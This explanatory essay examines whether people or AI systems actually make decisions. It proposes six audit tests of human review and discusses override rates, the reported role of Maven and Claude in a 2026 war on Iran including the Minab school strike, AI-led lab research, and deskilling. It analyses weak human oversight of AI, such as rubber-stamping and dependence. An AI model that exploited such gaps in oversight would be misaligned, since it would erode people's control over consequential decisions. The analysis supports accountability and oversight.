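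Courts have occasionally examined whether directors knew enough to exercise the authority they formally held. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English judge held that directors may delegate but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise the people they rely on. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation, without studying what it was worth. A board that approved an automated system's merger plan with as little scrutiny would be in a similar position.

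Later boards faced less severe consequences because in 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies did so. Directors who approve a machine's strategy in good faith without understanding it could therefore breach their duty and pay nothing, although stockholders can still vote them out.

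## How to tell whether people or the system decided

The minutes are the same whether a director studied a system's strategy for a month or approved it without reading it, so an auditor has to look at what happened before the vote. A 2022 essay on military command in E-International Relations treats a decision as the output of a process rather than a single moment. If software has already gathered the facts and drawn up the options, an institution may have given up much of its control before anyone votes.

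### Six tests of a human decision

Suppose the public AI institute's system proposes monthly transfers between projects and the finance director approves them. An auditor could use six tests to judge whether she is really deciding.

| Test | Sign that she decides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has long enough to read and question each proposal | A quick approval may follow weeks of earlier study, and a slow one may have sat unread in her inbox |
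| Information | She uses facts that did not come from the system | Her second source may copy the same faulty records |
| Power to refuse | She can reject a proposal without penalty | The rules may protect her while her manager complains about every delay |
| Recorded reasons | The file explains her choice | The system may have drafted the reasons, or she may have invented them afterwards |
| Rate of changes | She sometimes amends or rejects a proposal | A low rate may mean good advice or no scrutiny |
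| A different output | She would reject a different proposal if the evidence did not support it | Good evidence ought to change her mind, so influence alone proves little |

Suppose a reviewer changes 2 of every 100 proposals the system makes. If only two were bad and she caught both, her record is perfect. If twenty were bad, she missed at least eighteen, even though she changed proposals at the same rate.

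Polish job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014, their software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The explanations included lack of time and fear of supervisors, so the clerks had less power to overrule the software than it seemed. A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because people sometimes overrule advice that is better than their own judgement.

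Planting mistakes can help the auditor interpret the director's rate of changes. Over six months, the auditor might mix 20 flawed transfers in with the real ones, each with a fault that a careful reader would find, such as a payment that would break a contract. If the director catches 17, her low rate of changes on ordinary proposals probably reflects good advice, but if she catches only three, she isn't checking. Somebody has to stop the flawed transfers she misses before any money moves, and a director who suspects a test may read more carefully than usual during it.

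The last test needs two comparisons. The auditor first changes the recommendation while keeping the evidence the same, then changes the evidence while keeping the recommendation the same. If decisions change with the recommendation but not with the evidence, the system is in effect deciding. The sepsis experiment made part of the first comparison by measuring how much more often physicians chose a treatment when the system recommended it.

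A board can't run this test on a real strategy, since it decides only once. The nearest substitute is to have each director write down a choice before seeing the system's output. If every director then switches from their own choice to the system's, and none can name a fact that persuaded them, the system probably decided.

### What is confirmed about Maven and Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data to help them find and rank targets. Much of what the public knows about its role comes from unnamed sources, so it helps to separate their claims from what officials have said on the record.

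The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in May in his *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also credits greater use of the systems with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours, so the seconds can't cover the whole process. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces there, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. He didn't name the AI tools his command used.

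Neither man mentioned Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts of its role come from press reports, first in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the *Post*'s report, in which two unnamed sources said that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Another unnamed source told The Independent that Claude helps staff get through intelligence reports faster but does not decide which targets to strike. Both accounts could be accurate, because ranking a target and approving it are different steps.

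At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion in June, the retired general Jack Shanahan also described Claude as part of Maven. He worked on Project Maven, which began the programme, and later ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre. Claude's presence in the system is therefore well reported, but how much of the work it did on any particular target is not.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

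News organisations widely report 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but they differ on whether these targets were struck or only selected. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Just Security reports that more than 1,000 were selected, which it says is ten times what the military could process before Maven.

One person who reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. To give every target an hour of one person's attention, the military would need 125 people on eight-hour shifts. The later pace was slower. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Council's audience that the 13,000 strikes took about 38 days. At that rate, one person reviewing continuously would have about four minutes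 for each strike, and ten people would have about 42 minutes.

These sums measure how fast the military struck, which may be very different from how long anyone spent on review. Military planners distinguish deliberate targets, which staff nominate and vet in advance, from dynamic ones, which appear during the fighting. Many of the first day's targets were probably deliberate, and analysts may have studied them for months. Shanahan assumes a person checked each one, though he thinks some conversations with the commander may have been very brief. For a dynamic target, the whole process can take less than ten minutes.

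He worries more about rubber-stamping after a couple of weeks, when commanders have worked through the prepared list and start demanding more targets. Stanley's statement omits the number of reviewers and the time they took, so outsiders can't properly apply the time test to any stage of the war.

### The September hearing and the school at Minab

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raised the question with members of Congress on 16 September. All five witnesses came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, so the hearing presented critics' arguments but not the Pentagon's reply.

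According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person pressing it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more interested in whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards than in how independent the system is. He warned that small changes to a statistical system's input can produce very different output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation.

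A strike on the first day of the war shows why these points matter. A missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported deaths range from just over 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

American records still classed the site as military. In a Bloomberg News investigation summarised in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, officials said that staff entered the school into Maven with that classification and that Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Bloomberg also found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an over-reliance on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon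 had not released its findings as of late November.

Others describe the strike as a human mistake. Shanahan, speaking months before Bloomberg's report and without inside knowledge, thought that people had failed to notice a change in an old database and that AI was not the root cause. David Petraeus, a former general and CIA director, told an NDTV conference that he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because people kept the faulty record, the system turned it into a recommendation, staff trusted the recommendation too much, and a person approved it.

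The information test is the most useful one in this case. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so a reviewer who looked outside the military's records could have learned what it was in a minute or two. A reviewer with a whole afternoon but only the old database might still have approved the strike. Automation bias would have meant assuming that somebody had already checked the facts on the screen because they were well organised.

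### How targets can add up to a strategy

Approving a single target is a tactical decision, but thirteen thousand approvals can together determine how a country fights a war, which neighbours it alienates and what remains to negotiate about. Under British doctrine, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces *could* lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they *should*. The essay gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also holding secret ceasefire talks, which might end if he were killed.

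Reviewers who consider targets one at a time can miss the combined effect of their decisions. Suppose each strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning a neutral government against the war. No reviewer would reject a valuable target over such a small risk. But over 1,000 independent strikes, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A cabinet might well refuse that risk if it had to vote on it, but no such vote is required because reviewers approve each strike separately.

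The ranking can also set the campaign's direction. If a system gives high scores to sites that are easy to identify in satellite images, the campaign will concentrate on buildings and bases. Whoever defined "importance" has then chosen a strategy, perhaps while thinking of the definition as a technical setting. The retailer makes the same mistake when it automates its daily prices and finds it has changed its position in the market.

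Something like this may have happened in Iran. Shanahan and Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the Council that Iran had chosen to attack oil and gas facilities and American bases with cheap drones and missiles rather than fight a conventional war. By July, according to Axios reporting cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted". In November Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Shanahan had asked what hitting a thousand targets a day was supposed to achieve, since ten well-chosen targets might be enough.

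That doesn't show that Maven chose the strategy. People decided to go to war, and Feldstein blames leaders for confusing the speed and scale of strikes with victory. O'Connor notes that American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, before this technology existed. The campaign might have gone the same way without Maven, only more slowly. A better test is whether a document set out what destroying these targets was meant to achieve, and whether anyone changed the ranking once Iran had turned to drones and shipping. If there is no such document, the target list probably served as the strategy.

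### The defence of faster targeting

There are serious arguments for these systems. Striking quickly can stop an enemy from repairing its forces, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officials claim this advantage for Maven. Tired people miss things, and Stanley describes analysts who used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Feldstein, although a critic, told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and decide which incoming missiles to deal with first.

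Human review without AI has also led to disasters. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Shanahan thinks a system could have helped at Minab by flagging that public maps showed a school. The War on the Rocks essay proposes adding a second AI that challenges every targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person decides. This would use some of the time that automation saves, though the second system could rely on the same faulty data as the first.

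The defence is weakest on evidence. Shanahan rightly wants a study comparing people alone, machines alone and the two together, but none is public for this war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when the system arrived and found no evidence that the system had reduced harm. The rise could have had other causes, such as a more intense campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in desert terrain, a figure repeated in Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. That figure is for a difficult setting and may describe an older version.

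Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. The Pentagon has been losing some of its ability to make such checks. Its inspector general reported in May that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its database, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. Maven reportedly both proposes strikes and analyses their results, so a check that relies on it may repeat its mistakes. McAuliffe recommends giving the assessment of a strike to a unit that did not carry it out.

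Congress has some ways to get better evidence. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed at the hearing that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties should record whether AI was involved. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about possible errors in AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). The Pentagon also plans to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, which Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, told senators "absolutely needs updating" (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). But he was talking about uses such as mine-hunting and missile defence, and new rules for those would not necessarily give anyone more time to review a target.

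### Who directs research at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish claims about how they divide work between people and AI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

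In the same month, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" refers to a level of automation that Anthropic labels AL4, in which people still supervise the work. Both companies reported on themselves, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Both also have reasons to want their results, since fast automation impresses investors and human control reassures governments.

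Neither claim establishes who chooses the direction of the research. A priority can be as broad as "make the model better at mathematics", which leaves open what to try, which results to pursue and when to give up. Suppose a laboratory's system runs 1,000 experiments a month and passes the 20 it ranks as most promising to the research director, who picks next month's priorities from them. She sets every priority without seeing the other 980 results. The institute's board would be in the same position if a system shortlisted its options.

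Anthropic's percentage has a different limitation because it measures a share of the work, whereas a strategy is a small set of choices that guides the rest. The 26% could consist entirely of long, routine experiments that people chose, or it could include the few decisions that determine what the next model will be like. Neither a rise to 50% nor a steady 26% would show whether people still controlled the direction.

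Records of human intervention help a little. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. This suggests people do more than approve finished work, but stepping in can mean either restarting a broken program or changing an experiment's aim. To judge who directs the research, an outside evaluator would want to know who first proposed each priority, how many of the system's proposals people rejected and why, and what the researchers had planned to do before they saw the system's results.

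### Leaders who consult chatbots

Ministers and executives usually consult chatbots in private, so there is less evidence. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked questions such as what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. Critics objected that nobody had elected ChatGPT. His spokesman replied that Kristersson used it for rough guidance and did not share sensitive information.

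By his own account, Kristersson's use looks like information-driven support, and asking for the opposite view is a sensible guard against flattery. Nobody outside his office can tell whether using the system changed any policy. The answer also depends on whether he had formed his own opinion before asking for a second one.

Britain has a better record for one minister, because *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, in early 2025. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. Most of these questions sought background information. The one about small businesses comes closer to policy, because the causes listed in an answer also suggest remedies. An auditor can learn from a chat history exactly what a minister asked and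 read, which is more than anyone usually knows about a conversation with an adviser, but not what he did with the answer.

Official adoption figures are even less useful for telling who made a decision. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's own AI platform had over 1.2 million users and 60,000 AI agents, some of which give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The user count doesn't distinguish an officer who checks a legal rule with an agent from one who lets the agent decide a doubtful case.

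In March 2025, the software company SAP published a survey of 300 American executives at large companies. 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned to make because of AI advice, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. SAP sells AI products for business, and survey answers about what people would do are weak evidence of what they have done. The 44% figure also doesn't separate executives who would use the system well, by changing a plan after seeing better evidence, from those who would change it because the system's answer sounded certain.

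An experiment in the *Harvard Business Review*, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), comes closer to separating the two. More than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and all could revise them. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its revised forecasts were worse than those of the group that had talked to colleagues. The experiment was narrow, covering one share over one month, and newer models may give better advice. Still, the managers who used ChatGPT passed two of the six tests, because they had formed a view first and could ignore the chatbot without penalty, and it moved them in the wrong direction.

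### Losing the ability to check

People who stop doing an analysis may gradually lose the ability to judge one. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

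The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so differences in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall in the detection rate. Recognising growths on a screen is also a visual skill that doctors practise every day. A board that makes one major decision a year has less practice to lose, and nobody can score its decisions, so its skill might fade without a measurable drop like the doctors'.

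A closer comparison is an accounting firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023). The firm relied for years on software to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When it stopped using the software, staff found they no longer knew how to do the work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running, because the results kept arriving and looked right. This is only one firm, but the process doesn't seem peculiar to accounting. A ministry that has a system write its options papers could also lose the skill without noticing.

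This kind of dependence makes a system's advice harder to refuse. Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute about domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and gave them six months to remove it. The military kept using it in the war. According to Anews, a person familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon had become so dependent on Claude that the government might use its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. This account comes from one unnamed person, and any supplier is hard to replace in the middle of a war. But officials who distrust a system's advice may have no alternative if their organisation can't manage without the system.

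The public AI institute could measure its dependence on the system with an annual exercise. Two directors and a few staff would take an old decision, write the options paper without the system, and record how long it took and what they missed. If they need three days, the board can reject a system's draft on Monday and still vote on Friday, but if they need three months, the board could hardly use its right to refuse when a decision is due that week.
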